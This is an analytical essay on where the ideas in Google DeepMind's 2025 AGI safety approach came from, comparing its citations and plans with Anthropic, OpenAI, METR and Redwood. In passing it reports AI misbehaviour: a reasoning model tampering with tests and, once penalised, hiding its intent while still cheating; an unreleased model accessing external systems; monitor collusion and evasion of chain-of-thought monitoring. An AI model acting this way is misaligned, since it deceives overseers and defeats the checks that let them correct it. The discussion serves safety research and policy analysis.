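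A proper tracing would start by listing the main alignment proposals from a year such as 2019, before looking at the plan. It would then record which authors the lab later employed and which ideas the lab adopted. If the lab adopted hires' ideas no more often than outsiders', that would count against the hired-critics explanation. A higher rate for hires would be harder to interpret, because labs tend to recruit people whose ideas they already like. In that case, the list would also need to include what the lab was working on before each person joined.

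## What the citations show

Shah and colleagues cite about 355 works in the misalignment section of the 2025 approach (section 6) alone. Separating the works by hires from those by outsiders gives a rough idea of whether people had to join the lab before the plan could use their ideas. It is only rough because researchers cite works for many reasons besides influence.

### Why researchers cite

Researchers cite work to acknowledge a debt, support a claim, mark a disagreement or show courtesy to others in the field. Section 6 has citations of all four kinds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a debt to Paul Christiano's 2014 essay for the idea of approval feedback. They cite psychology research from 1977 to support their warning that people may favour AI answers that match their own opinions. They begin the part on interpretability by saying they do not mean to survey the field and listing five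 existing surveys, probably as a courtesy.

Disagreement is the most misleading of the four for anyone counting citations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find which statements a language model represents as true without being given any answers. Their method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives logically consistent answers to a statement and its opposite. Farquhar, Shah and others at the lab then showed that arbitrary patterns pass this test equally well, and that in practice the method found whatever feature of the data was most prominent. Some later work by other groups was more encouraging. The plan discusses the method as an example of testing an assumption until it fails, so it would be wrong to count it as an outside idea the lab had adopted.

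In a 2008 review of research on citing, Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel concluded that scientists cite partly to acknowledge intellectual debts and partly for other reasons, some of them social. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked researchers about particular works they had cited in recent papers, including how good the works were and how much they had influenced the citing paper. The survey covered nearly 10,000 researchers, according to LSE's *Citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022), an account by one of the team.

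More than half of the citations reflected little or no influence. Citations to already highly cited works were two to three times more likely to reflect substantial influence. The researchers also showed citation counts to some survey respondents and hid them from others, and found that low counts made people think less of a paper. Most readers had found the papers through database searches, which often display those counts, according to Social Science Space's *Citation counts aren't necessarily a proxy for influence* (2022).

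These are authors' own reports, and people can forget or play down what influenced them. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* has a supplement with separate sections on this bias and on the authors who did not respond. The survey covered academic papers, and a company's research plan that mentions hundreds of works in passing may contain even more courtesy citations. If the figure of half is roughly right for section 6, about 180 of its references had little effect on the plan.

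### Sorting the references

Anyone with the plan and its bibliography can repeat the following count:

1. List every work that section 6 cites, counting each once.
2. If any named author of a work is also an author of the plan, put it in one of the first two groups, depending on whether it appeared before or after that person joined the lab.
3. Put the remaining works from rival AI developers, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, in the third group.
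4. Put the remaining alignment research in the fourth group, if there is no public sign that the lab ever hired its authors.
5. Put everything else in the fifth.

The figures below cover the first 268 works in alphabetical order, from Abdar to Rechkemmer, about three-quarters of the total. They come from a single hand count that relied on general knowledge of where people worked and when, so they could easily be off by several works.

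| Group | Works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan authors, before joining | 10 | Dragan's 2016 work on machines that learn what people want |
| Plan authors, at the lab | 24 | The 2018 agenda on reward modelling |
| Plan authors, joining date unclear | 3 | A 2024 paper on AI agents that Popa co-wrote |
| Rival labs | 45 | Anthropic's study of models with hidden harmful behaviour |
| Outside alignment researchers | 66 | Christiano's essays |
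| Everything else | 120 | Psychology, statistics and general machine learning |

The rule for joint papers favors the lab. The 2017 paper that introduced learning from human preferences counts as the lab's work because Shane Legg is a co-author, even though its first author, Christiano, was then at OpenAI. Several interpretability papers with outside first authors and Neel Nanda as last author also count as the lab's.

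Other papers are misclassified in the opposite direction. DeepMind hired Geoffrey Irving after his 2018 paper on debate, but he left before the plan appeared, so the paper counts as a rival lab's work. DeepMind's 2022 paper on training the Sparrow chatbot shares no named authors with the plan, so it is missing from the second group. The bibliography also cuts long author lists to about ten names, which may hide other cases.

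The fourth group is the least certain, because nobody publishes a list of everyone a lab has employed. Richard Ngo, the first author of one paper on why alignment is hard, is generally known in the field to have worked at DeepMind years earlier. People at the lab may have encountered his ideas through his time there or through his published work.

The count stops at Rechkemmer, so it leaves out works whose first author is Shah or Turner. Section 6 cites at least two that Shah wrote as a doctoral researcher, one on modelling human biases and one on machines that learn their goals from people. It also cites Turner's 2023 work on steering vectors, though which group that belongs in depends on when he joined. A complete count would add a few works to the first group and more work by outsiders to the fourth.

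### Outsiders appear more often than hires

Works by outside alignment researchers outnumber the plan authors' earlier works 66 to 10. The plan authors' total would still be far smaller if it included the three unclear cases and the missing works by Shah and Turner. Ideas could therefore enter the plan without Google DeepMind hiring the people who proposed them.

Christiano wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 268 works, including the ones on debate and approval feedback. He never worked for DeepMind, yet he has more of these works to his name than the plan's thirty authors combined produced before they joined.

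Citations to hires might reflect more influence than citations to outsiders, since people probably read a colleague's work more carefully. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of the hires' cited works influenced the plan and only 30% of the outsiders' did, that would leave 6 works by hires and about 20 by outsiders, a smaller gap that still supports the same conclusion.

But a comparison per person could favour the hires, because there are far more alignment researchers outside the lab than on the plan's byline. If there were 400 outside, another invented number, they would average one cited work for every six people, while the plan's authors average one earlier work for every three. Such a difference could arise because hiring someone makes the lab more likely to use their ideas, or because the lab hires people whose work it already reads. The citation count is consistent with both explanations.

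The ten earlier works also come from only four people. Anca Dragan co-wrote four, Nanda four, and Arthur Conmy and Noah Goodman one each. None is by Turner or Scott Emmons, the two authors who best fit the label "hired critic". Emmons's 2024 paper on how human feedback can encourage deception, with Leon Lang as first author, is not in the plan's bibliography.

The missing citation counts against the claim that Emmons brought that argument into the plan, because he or a colleague would probably have cited the paper if he had. Suppose the chance of omitting it was 0.3 if he brought in the argument and 0.8 if he did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.375, which would reduce even odds to 3 to 8. He could still have influenced something else.

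Dragan's case shows that a citation may mean little even when the person cited is senior. Her 2016 paper, written with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, proposed that machines learn an uncertain goal from people's behaviour instead of being given a fixed objective. The plan devotes one sentence to this idea, as a possible way to get machines to accept correction, and then says that training for this may not require a different algorithm. As head of the lab's safety work, Dragan was unusually well placed to give the idea more room.

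### Redwood and the untrusted insider

Shah and colleagues cite researchers at Redwood Research heavily when describing the second line of defence. Ryan Greenblatt or Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood, is an author of 12 of the 268 works cited. A few of these are joint papers with Anthropic, one was co-written by David Lindner, an author of the plan, and another is from 2018, before Redwood existed. Even so, the plan cites these two people from a small nonprofit about as often as it cites earlier work by all its own authors combined.

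There is no public sign that DeepMind ever employed either of them, and neither co-wrote the plan. But Conmy, who is on DeepMind's staff, worked on interpretability at Redwood in 2022, again according to general knowledge in the field, and section 6 cites a paper from that year that he and Shlegeris wrote with others. That paper is not about control, and the Redwood control papers that the plan cites date from 2024 or later. DeepMind could have learned about control from reading, from its advisers at Redwood, or from Conmy, and only the last depends on a hire.

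The citations to Redwood are mostly in the parts on monitoring and safety cases. The part on computer security is about a page long and cites six works, none of them from Redwood. Two are about giving an AI agent only the access it needs for its task. The other four are about the growing ability of AI systems to carry out cyberattacks, and two of those come from Project Zero, Google's own security research team.

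Popa co-wrote one of those last two, the 2024 paper by Shishir Patil and colleagues. Her career was otherwise the only reason to connect her with the idea of the untrusted insider. The citation makes it more likely that she wrote this part or commented on it, although a colleague could have found the paper without her. It does not show that she proposed the comparison.

The paragraph on insider controls, which recommends giving the AI system its own identity and permissions, cites nobody. These measures may be too familiar in computer security to need a source. The lack of a citation also fits Shah's description of the infrastructure as his team's own emphasis. If an outside critic had supplied the measures, DeepMind would probably have cited that critic, since it credits Redwood freely a few pages earlier.

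### When the hire came from the rival

Interpretability takes up about ten of section 6's 38 pages and is the hardest part to classify. Nanda, who had also worked at Anthropic, is a named author of 18 of the 37 cited works by the plan's authors, so the lab's apparent reliance on its own people is largely reliance on him.

In discussing attempts to work out a model's algorithm directly from its weights, Shah and colleagues cite a 2021 paper from Anthropic's interpretability series and a 2023 paper by Nanda. These sources overlap because Nanda, whom DeepMind hired, is also the second author of the rival lab's paper. He also co-wrote a 2022 paper in the same series on models designed to be easier to interpret, which Shah and colleagues cite partly as a warning that the benefits of such designs may be illusory.

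Under the rule for joint papers, both Anthropic papers count as a plan author's earlier work. Sorting by employer would move them to the rival labs' group and change the totals from 10 and 45 to 8 and 47. The difference is small, but it shows that the five groups are not separate routes for ideas, since these two papers are both a hire's earlier work and a rival lab's research.

Attribution patching is a clear example. It approximates activation patching, a method that tests which parts of a model are responsible for an answer. A researcher might run a model on "I hated that movie, it was" and then on "I loved that movie, it was". They copy one component's output from the second run into the first and check whether the model now continues with a positive word. If it does, that component probably carries information about sentiment. Repeating this for every component of a large model takes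 a lot of computation, and attribution patching estimates the results much faster.

The plan cites Nanda's 2023 description of the method and a 2024 paper in which the lab improved it. Shah and Nanda are among that paper's co-authors. Nanda had started the project at Anthropic (general knowledge in the field), so the idea went from a rival's research team to an individual and then to the lab. He had already published it, so the lab could have used it without hiring him, but his presence probably explains why the lab worked on it so soon.

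The plan credits work on sparse autoencoders by Anthropic, OpenAI, the lab itself and several outside researchers. One outside group, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published in 2023, the same year as Anthropic's first large study. So many groups were pursuing the technique that the lab would probably have tried it without employing Nanda. That favours convergence or imitation over hiring as the explanation, even though Nanda is an author of the lab's own paper on the technique.

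To judge which explanation is right for interpretability as a whole, it would help to know what the lab's interpretability researchers were doing before Nanda arrived, because more citations would not settle the question. The bibliography includes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's language models, that lists him with Shah and other lab staff. He was therefore working with them at least a year before the latest joining date that his career history alone would allow. If the lab was already trying to reverse-engineer language models in 2022, he strengthened an existing programme. Otherwise, his arrival and the rival's example could both have started one.

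### Citing oneself

Shah and colleagues wrote or co-wrote 37 of the 268 works, or about 14%. People cite their own work partly because they know it best and partly because they want others to read it, so this share is not good evidence that the lab's own results determined the plan. Outside section 6, the plan lists five earlier reviews of AGI safety research, and members of the same team wrote or co-wrote three of them. Having already reviewed the field several times, the team would naturally have had its own papers to hand.

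Some self-citations are still informative. The one for MONA is to an experiment that gave the lab a reason to include the method, while a citation to one of the lab's papers in a list of six gives no such reason.

### What never reaches the references

Shah and colleagues thank ten people for comments on a draft, including Michael Dennis. A short passage in section 6 discusses training an agent as though an adversary will choose the situation where the agent has the most room to improve. This should make the agent less overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. The passage cites five works, including three co-written by an M. Dennis who is almost certainly the same person.

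Dennis may have suggested the passage, or the plan's authors may have asked him to check it because they were already citing him. Either way, the five-group count misses him because he is not one of the plan's authors. Been Kim, who is also thanked, co-wrote a 2018 study that the plan describes at length. In that study, some popular methods for explaining image classifiers produced much the same pictures after researchers had scrambled parts of the network. A fuller count would include everyone in the acknowledgements as a possible inside source, along with the date each person joined.

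Influence through online forums is easier to see in this field than in most. The plan cites many blog posts, two essays by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, and even a comment Christiano left under someone else's post. Authors who cite a comment are unlikely to omit a forum post because it is informal, so the absence of a well-known post is slightly stronger evidence against its influence here than it would be in a medical journal.

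Citations don't record conversations, such as a talk in a corridor or a meeting in which a colleague objected to the first draft. Economists who use patent citations to trace ideas between firms have the same problem. References are especially poor evidence about priorities. If a new member of the team persuaded Shah to give monitoring twice as much space, the plan would cite the research on monitoring but not the person who argued for the extra space.

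## Comparison with other labs' plans

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish safety plans. If an idea in DeepMind's 2025 approach appeared earlier in one of those plans, DeepMind might have adopted it even without the critics it hired.

In their short statement on related work, Shah and colleagues name two rival documents. They call Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the most similar to their own, apart from their own greater emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. The other, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), made automating alignment research its main aim.

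Both rival documents were more than two years old by April 2025. Comparing a plan only with old documents can make it look more distinctive than it was, so a fair comparison should also include what the two rivals published shortly before DeepMind's plan.

### Five documents side by side

In August 2022 OpenAI planned to train models on people's feedback, then have models help people evaluate work that was too hard to judge unaided, and eventually have models do alignment research. The last step depends on such research being much easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI already had some evidence for the middle step, because people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when the model wrote critical comments on them. It also admitted that it was investing too little in robustness and interpretability.

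Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. It therefore spread its research over several areas, including interpretability, AI help with oversight, and experiments that deliberately train dangerous traits into small models. It expected to learn mostly from experiments on highly capable models and to change its plans as results came in. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach is similarly broad and experimental, which is presumably why Shah and colleagues singled out Anthropic's document.

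In January 2025 Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that members of its alignment team thought important. Anthropic said it was not working on all of them, so the list is better evidence of what its researchers were thinking about than of what the company planned to do.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is undated but probably appeared in March 2025. It uses the name "AI Security Institute" for the UK body, which adopted that name only in February 2025.

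In this table, "first" means first among these five documents, which is not the same as having invented the idea.

| Element | OpenAI, August 2022 | Anthropic, March 2023 | Anthropic, January 2025 | OpenAI, early 2025 | Shah and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with oversight | Main direction (first) | Central | Included | Included | Shared |
| Training for unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Admits doing too little | Automated red-teaming (first) | Included | Included | Shared, with more weight than Anthropic gave it in 2023 |
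| Interpretability | Admits doing too little | A major bet (first) | Included | Absent | Shared, as an enabler |
| Rewarding good steps instead of good results | Absent | Rated very promising (first) | Not a topic | Absent | Shared with Anthropic, through MONA |
| Monitoring a model that may be misaligned | Absent | Not a research area | A full section (first) | Brief | Shared |
| Limiting what a misaligned model can reach | One remark about internet access | Not a research area | Brief | Brief | Distinctive in treating the model as an untrusted insider |
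| Automating alignment research | Main aim (first) | In passing | Not a topic | In passing | Shared, as an aid |
| Smooth growth in capabilities | Expected, with caveats (first) | Predictable overall, with sudden surprises | Not a topic | Central | Shared, as a stated assumption |

Most of the plan was therefore already in Anthropic's documents. Two of the plan's three stated differences from Anthropic, robust training and monitoring, had also shrunk by January 2025. Anthropic's list proposes having one AI read another's inputs and outputs, watching a model's internal activity as it runs, and flagging behaviour that is merely unusual. Like the 2025 approach, it warns that a monitor might collude with the model it watches.

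The list also overlaps substantially with DeepMind's safety cases. According to Anthropic, a developer might argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it is aligned well enough not to, or that safeguards would stop it even if it tried.

DeepMind probably did not take these priorities from the list. Its team had published an argument for robust training and monitoring five months earlier, and parts of the plan were already in draft. A common source is more plausible, at least for monitoring. Anthropic bases much of the list's monitoring section on a 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research, the group Shah credits for his thinking about control. Staff at both labs could have reached the same position from that paper.

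OpenAI's 2025 statement came too late to have had much influence on DeepMind's plan, but the dangers it lists (human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption) roughly match three of DeepMind's four risk areas. However, OpenAI counts any unintended harm from an AI's actions as misalignment, while DeepMind requires the AI to know that the developer would object. That condition goes back to a 2022 definition by DeepMind's Alignment Team, so DeepMind probably did not copy it from a rival.

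OpenAI also says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment and now sees it as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. DeepMind's view moved in the same direction between 2022 and 2025. Both labs had watched the same models improve over those years, so neither needed a new hire to change its view. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well, because the gradual view supports its policy of releasing products and learning from them.

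Anthropic's 2023 document contains an early version of Turner's concern about training data. Anthropic asked whether a model that role-played a deceptive AI was merely repeating text from its training or had come to see AI assistants that way. To find out, it was developing ways to trace a model's outputs back to the training data. Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals, was therefore already studying the problem two years before Turner's post, although it did not suggest removing gloomy predictions about AI, as he later did.

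### What the labs adopted later

The untrusted insider remains the best example of an idea in DeepMind's plan that its rivals lacked, but Anthropic now has a close equivalent. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development work. It plans to use AI to search those records for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

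In the same update, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. It still plans to keep its public constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, in line with the one it trains them on. Its remaining goals with target dates concern security, misuse investigations, internal monitoring and government policy. Meanwhile, DeepMind's team has moved more of its alignment work into Gemini, so the two labs' published priorities on alignment are less alike than they were in 2025.

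OpenAI has also tightened its internal controls. In May 2026 it still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI responded by restricting network access and permissions across its research systems and strengthening the isolated environments in which models run.

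An incident like that would push almost any lab towards the same controls, whoever worked there. DeepMind would therefore probably have adopted them by 2026 even if nobody had proposed them in time for the 2025 approach. The person who proposed them may have led the lab to adopt them about a year earlier.

However, DeepMind's plan had been public for more than a year by then, and its rivals may have learned from it. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it wants this kind of exchange, with other developers taking inspiration from its goals and publishing their own for it to learn from. Its 2026 policy also lists setting an example among the ways the company hopes to change the industry. A rival's plan published after April 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of independent thinking than an earlier one.

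### Why similar plans are weak evidence

In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented evidence that certain marriage and descent customs tended to occur together in societies around the world. Francis Galton asked how many of those societies were independent cases, since several might have inherited or borrowed their customs from one source. Researchers still call this Galton's problem. It applies to AI labs because they share sources and staff.

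The interest that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind share in debate, a method for supervising advanced AI, goes back to one 2018 paper from OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both name the method in the 2022 and 2023 documents, and DeepMind made it the main focus of its oversight work. Of the three people who proposed debate in that paper, Dario Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic and Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind.

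OpenAI's 2022 plan has an even closer connection to DeepMind. Its main method for helping people evaluate AI was based on recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind had published in 2018. Jan Leike was the first author of both documents, having moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in between, so OpenAI's plan is not independent support for DeepMind's. He joined Anthropic in 2024 (general knowledge in the field).

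A rival lab's publication of the same idea can greatly change the odds that DeepMind needed the hire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival without the hire has a 0.8 probability of publishing the idea if DeepMind would have adopted it anyway, and a 0.4 probability if DeepMind needed the hire. One such publication gives a likelihood ratio of 2 against needing the hire, and two independent ones give a ratio of 4. If the second rival took the idea from the first, the ratio stays close to 2.

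Independent discoveries are also common. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people usually make a scientific discovery separately, or would have if someone else had not published first. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Some later critics objected that in many such cases the discoveries look the same only when described loosely. Comparing labs' plans carries the same risk, because "AI help with oversight" covers methods that work quite differently.

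Merton still thought individuals mattered, because a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many other people. A hire could matter to a lab in the same way. Even if others would eventually have proposed each of the hire's ideas, the lab would have had to wait for several people to do it.

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar, even when this does not make them work better. They described three pressures. Governments and powerful partners may require certain practices. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. Members of a profession learn the same methods and standards, then take them from one employer to the next.

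That third pressure works partly through hiring. DiMaggio and Powell pointed out that employers in a field often recruit from the same few universities and from one another, so the people they choose already think alike. Alignment research is a small field, and many people in it have passed through the same groups, such as CHAI, Redwood or the MATS training programme. If every lab recruits from these groups, hiring will itself make the labs' plans converge, so hired critics and field-wide convergence are partly the same explanation.

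If Scott Emmons had turned DeepMind down, the lab could have hired someone else with similar training, and the plan might have changed very little. The plan would probably have been quite different if DeepMind had refused to hire anyone from the alignment community. Anthropic published the same idea, which is some evidence that DeepMind didn't need a particular hire. But because Anthropic recruits from the same community, its publication is hardly any evidence of what DeepMind would have planned without hiring from that community.

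### Who was first with a safety framework

Safety frameworks are an easier case because the companies published dated versions. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September that year (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December (general knowledge in the field). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy took effect (Google DeepMind, 2024).

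The idea came from outside all three companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, so his influence on the labs' plans extended beyond research on oversight.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, several of them after jointly promising governments that they would. METR found that all twelve contained safeguards for deploying models, some provision for accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The companies were following a proposal that one nonprofit had made and Anthropic had tested, so their agreement is not overwhelming evidence that any sensible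 company would write such a policy independently.

Google DeepMind's second framework links to METR's account of these policies, to the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, and to guidance from the UK government and an industry association. These links are good evidence that the lab's staff were working from other organisations' examples, but they do not show whether DeepMind was following its rivals or had been persuaded by METR directly.

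DeepMind has a better claim to originality for its framework's section on misalignment. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the framework's second version made DeepMind the first company to add such a section. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025) describes that version. The section was originally titled "Deceptive Alignment", and Google's *Responsible AI* describes its subject as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control.

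METR's comparison supports the claim if we take "misalignment" literally. In December 2025, METR listed misalignment as a type of threat only for DeepMind's framework. But it listed "loss of control" for the frameworks of the South Korean internet company Naver and Elon Musk's xAI. Naver published its framework in mid-2024, before DeepMind added its section (again, general knowledge in the field). If Naver's first version already covered loss of control, DeepMind was not the first company to address the broader danger.

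Shah and Farquhar anticipate part of this objection. They accept that misalignment overlaps with autonomy and automated AI research, which some earlier frameworks covered, but they regard it as a distinct subject. A model can act for a long time without help and still do exactly what its developer wants, whereas a misaligned model works against the developer.

But the thresholds in DeepMind's framework blur this distinction, because they measure what a model can do, not what it is trying to do. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it could undermine human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if monitors check its outputs, including its written reasoning. A perfectly aligned model could reach both levels. The section therefore covers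 how much harm a model could do *if* it were misaligned, which is close to what a company would ask about loss of control.

DeepMind was therefore the first to use the name and, among the three leading labs, the first to treat deceptive behaviour as a separate category. Being first is little evidence about the role of hiring. The best-documented outside contribution to the section on deceptive behaviour came from Redwood and Apollo Research, which DeepMind consulted without employing their staff. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the lab merged the category with the one for AI research and development in April 2026, three months before Shah and Farquhar called the two subjects distinct.

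### Reading a model's written reasoning

A person or another AI can read a model's chain of thought for signs that the model is planning to cheat or cause harm. DeepMind's team now claims to have changed other researchers' minds about how useful this is.

Researchers had doubted the method because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A model might recognise the answer to an easy problem immediately and then write a plausible explanation. Shah and Farquhar recall usually hearing that such reasoning was "unfaithful" and therefore effectively useless. Their team thought this conclusion was wrong for hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, the information it needs must be somewhere in the text. They call this the necessity argument.

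The team acknowledges a limit to the argument, which is that the information may be in the text but people might not understand how the model has expressed it. They say models now reason mostly in ordinary language because they learned from human-written text. Training could change this, so the team has studied when a developer can safely adjust a model's written reasoning without making it harder to read.

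Anthropic's list from January 2025 partly supports DeepMind's account of the earlier mood. In it, Anthropic warned that models "don't always say what they think" and might systematically misrepresent their reasoning. But Anthropic did not dismiss the method. It called for more research on detecting unfaithful reasoning and on making reasoning faithful, which would hardly be worthwhile if the text were useless. DeepMind may therefore have overstated how strong the opposing view was, at least at Anthropic.

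In March 2025, OpenAI published a paper in which Bowen Baker and colleagues gave a reasoning model programming tasks and had a weaker model read its chain of thought. The weaker model often caught the reasoning model planning to cheat, for example by tampering with the tests its program had to pass. The researchers then penalised the reasoning model for writing such thoughts. With enough of this training, it stopped stating its intention to cheat but kept cheating. They advised developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind to a chain of thought.

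A few weeks later, DeepMind's plan gave similar advice about monitoring in general. Shah and colleagues suggest not using a monitor to train the model it watches, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. This worry was older than OpenAI's experiment. Yudkowsky had included it in his 2022 list of arguments, and members of DeepMind's Alignment Team had replied to that list, so the team already knew the argument, though OpenAI's result probably made the advice more convincing.

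DeepMind had also considered relying on models' written reasoning before OpenAI's paper appeared. Its February 2025 framework suggested automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a first safeguard against deception. So the lab did not need to get the idea from OpenAI, although it had not yet published its main experiments on when such monitoring works.

In July 2025 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that written reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI, and asked them to consider how their training decisions might damage it. The authors included Baker, Shah, Greenblatt from Redwood, and Irving, who by then worked for the UK government. According to Shah and Farquhar, the paper's first figure presents the necessity argument.

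If DeepMind's team supplied the argument, that figure is the best public evidence that DeepMind influenced the other labs, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI had already demonstrated that a monitor could catch real misbehaviour, and reasoning models were becoming more common, so everyone had new reasons to take the method seriously. Shah and Farquhar say only that their "impression" is that their work moved the field, and they have an obvious interest in thinking so. OpenAI similarly says that its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the industry's joint safety commitments.

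Influence probably ran in both directions. An OpenAI experiment suggested that the method was useful but had serious weaknesses. DeepMind explained when written reasoning should be informative, then tested that explanation. Later documents from Anthropic and OpenAI could strengthen DeepMind's claim if they cited the necessity argument as a reason the labs changed their minds. The claim would be weaker if they cited only OpenAI's results.

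A hired critic may have been important here. Emmons, who signed the joint position paper, was also first author on DeepMind's experimental paper on the necessity argument. The experiment tested whether models could hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, and the models struggled to do so. If this work persuaded people at other labs, their plans would have come to resemble DeepMind's partly because DeepMind had hired him, and the resemblance could be mistaken for evidence that he had made no difference.

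## Google's priorities and outside obligations

Google pays for the lab's safety research and sells the models the researchers are trying to make safe. Its interests might explain the 2025 approach better than hires, rivals or experiments do. If so, the approach should favour measures that suit Google's products, cost little, use the company's existing strengths and help it meet its legal duties. Changes to the approach should also follow events that affect the company, such as a merger or a new regulation, more closely than the arrival of new researchers.

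Much of the plan suits Google, but that is weak evidence that Google's interests shaped it. A researcher who did not care about the company's profits would still prefer the cheaper of two equally good measures and ask Google's security engineers for help. The most useful passages are those where Google's interests would have led to different text than the authors' stated reasons.

### Quick measures and slow research

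Shah and colleagues prefer safety measures that fit the current training process. One explanation is corporate: these measures barely disturb Gemini's release schedule. The researchers' stated reason is that AGI may arrive soon.

The forecasts they cite only partly support this choice. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 15% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A 15% chance within a few years is a good reason to have safeguards ready. But Cotra's figures also imply a 50% chance that slower research would have at least fifteen years to produce results. Short timelines therefore explain the plan's quick measures better than its omission of most slow ones.

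Shah and colleagues also say that some areas are too immature for them to be confident of any benefit. They name agent foundations, the theory of what it means to be a rational agent, and the science of deep learning. The lab had already tried work on the science of deep learning. In their August 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues describe research on grokking, in which a neural network starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Their explanation of grokking correctly predicted several new effects, but the work mostly failed to improve safety as they had hoped, and they stopped investing in the area. That result is enough to explain why they left the science of deep learning out. They report no similar trial of agent foundations, so pressure from the company could still explain that omission.

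*rohin shah on agi safety*, a LessWrong post about Shah's second interview with 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that the team often plans three months to five years ahead. That would rule out most slow research in any organisation, but the team's horizon may be this short because it works at a company that keeps releasing new models.

A change in the lab's forecasts would make it possible to tell the two readings apart. If its researchers came to expect powerful AI only in the 2040s and still worked only on what fitted Gemini, short timelines could no longer explain that choice.

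### What safety costs

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards against misuse can slow development or block useful applications, which is one reason the lab tests for dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards. They also acknowledge that a monitor can flag harmless requests, delay answers and use a lot of computing power. In one place they give a commercial motive, writing that keeping attackers away from a model's weights protects intellectual property as well as preventing misuse. Either motive would have been enough to put weight security in the plan, so we can't infer that the commercial one was necessary.

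Some of the other measures the paper discusses would make Google's products less convenient. A lab might demand government-issued identification from people who want access to dangerous capabilities, and might have to stop them from using VPNs, which hide a user's location. A coding agent might be allowed to read the internet but write to only a few approved sites. If commercial interests had governed the text, someone would probably have cut or softened these passages. Still, discussing an inconvenient measure in a research paper is much easier for Google than imposing it on customers.

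### Google's strength in security

Google is unusually strong in computer security, and the plan's authors include security specialists such as Popa. The corporate explanation is that the plan emphasises security because the company was already good at it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated company page, lists stronger security protocols first among the lab's recent research.

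But Google's expertise explains the plan's defenses against the theft of model weights better than its defenses against the untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues discuss theft in some detail, including processors that keep a model encrypted while it runs, and cite Google Cloud's own practice as a precedent. They write much less about the untrusted insider and call their thinking there "particularly tentative". If the insider idea had come from Google's security engineers, that part would probably have been more developed.

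The stated reason for the insider defences is that AI systems are getting better at cyberattacks, and a misaligned model might attack the computers it runs on and copy itself elsewhere. Google's changing products gave it another reason to care. *demis hassabis google deepmind the podcast*, a listener's notes on an interview with the lab's chief executive, records his view that the next generation of AI would be agents and that DeepMind was in a good position to build them. Shah and colleagues consider controls on a system's tools much more important for agents than for chatbots, so a lab about to sell agents needed such controls sooner. But OpenAI and Anthropic were building agents too, so this supports field-wide convergence about as well as it supports an explanation specific to Google.

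### Governance, structural risks and regulation

Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, but leave it out of the plan because, they say, it requires wider engagement from society. They exclude structural risks for a similar reason. Both omissions could also reflect Google's corporate interests, since the company may prefer not to publish a document that asks for regulation or questions its own products.

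The structural risks that Google DeepMind's researchers list include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and a future in which everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions. A company can address both by designing its products differently, so the stated reason fits them less well than it fits inequality or surveillance. However, a company determined to avoid the subject would probably not have let its researchers publish the list.

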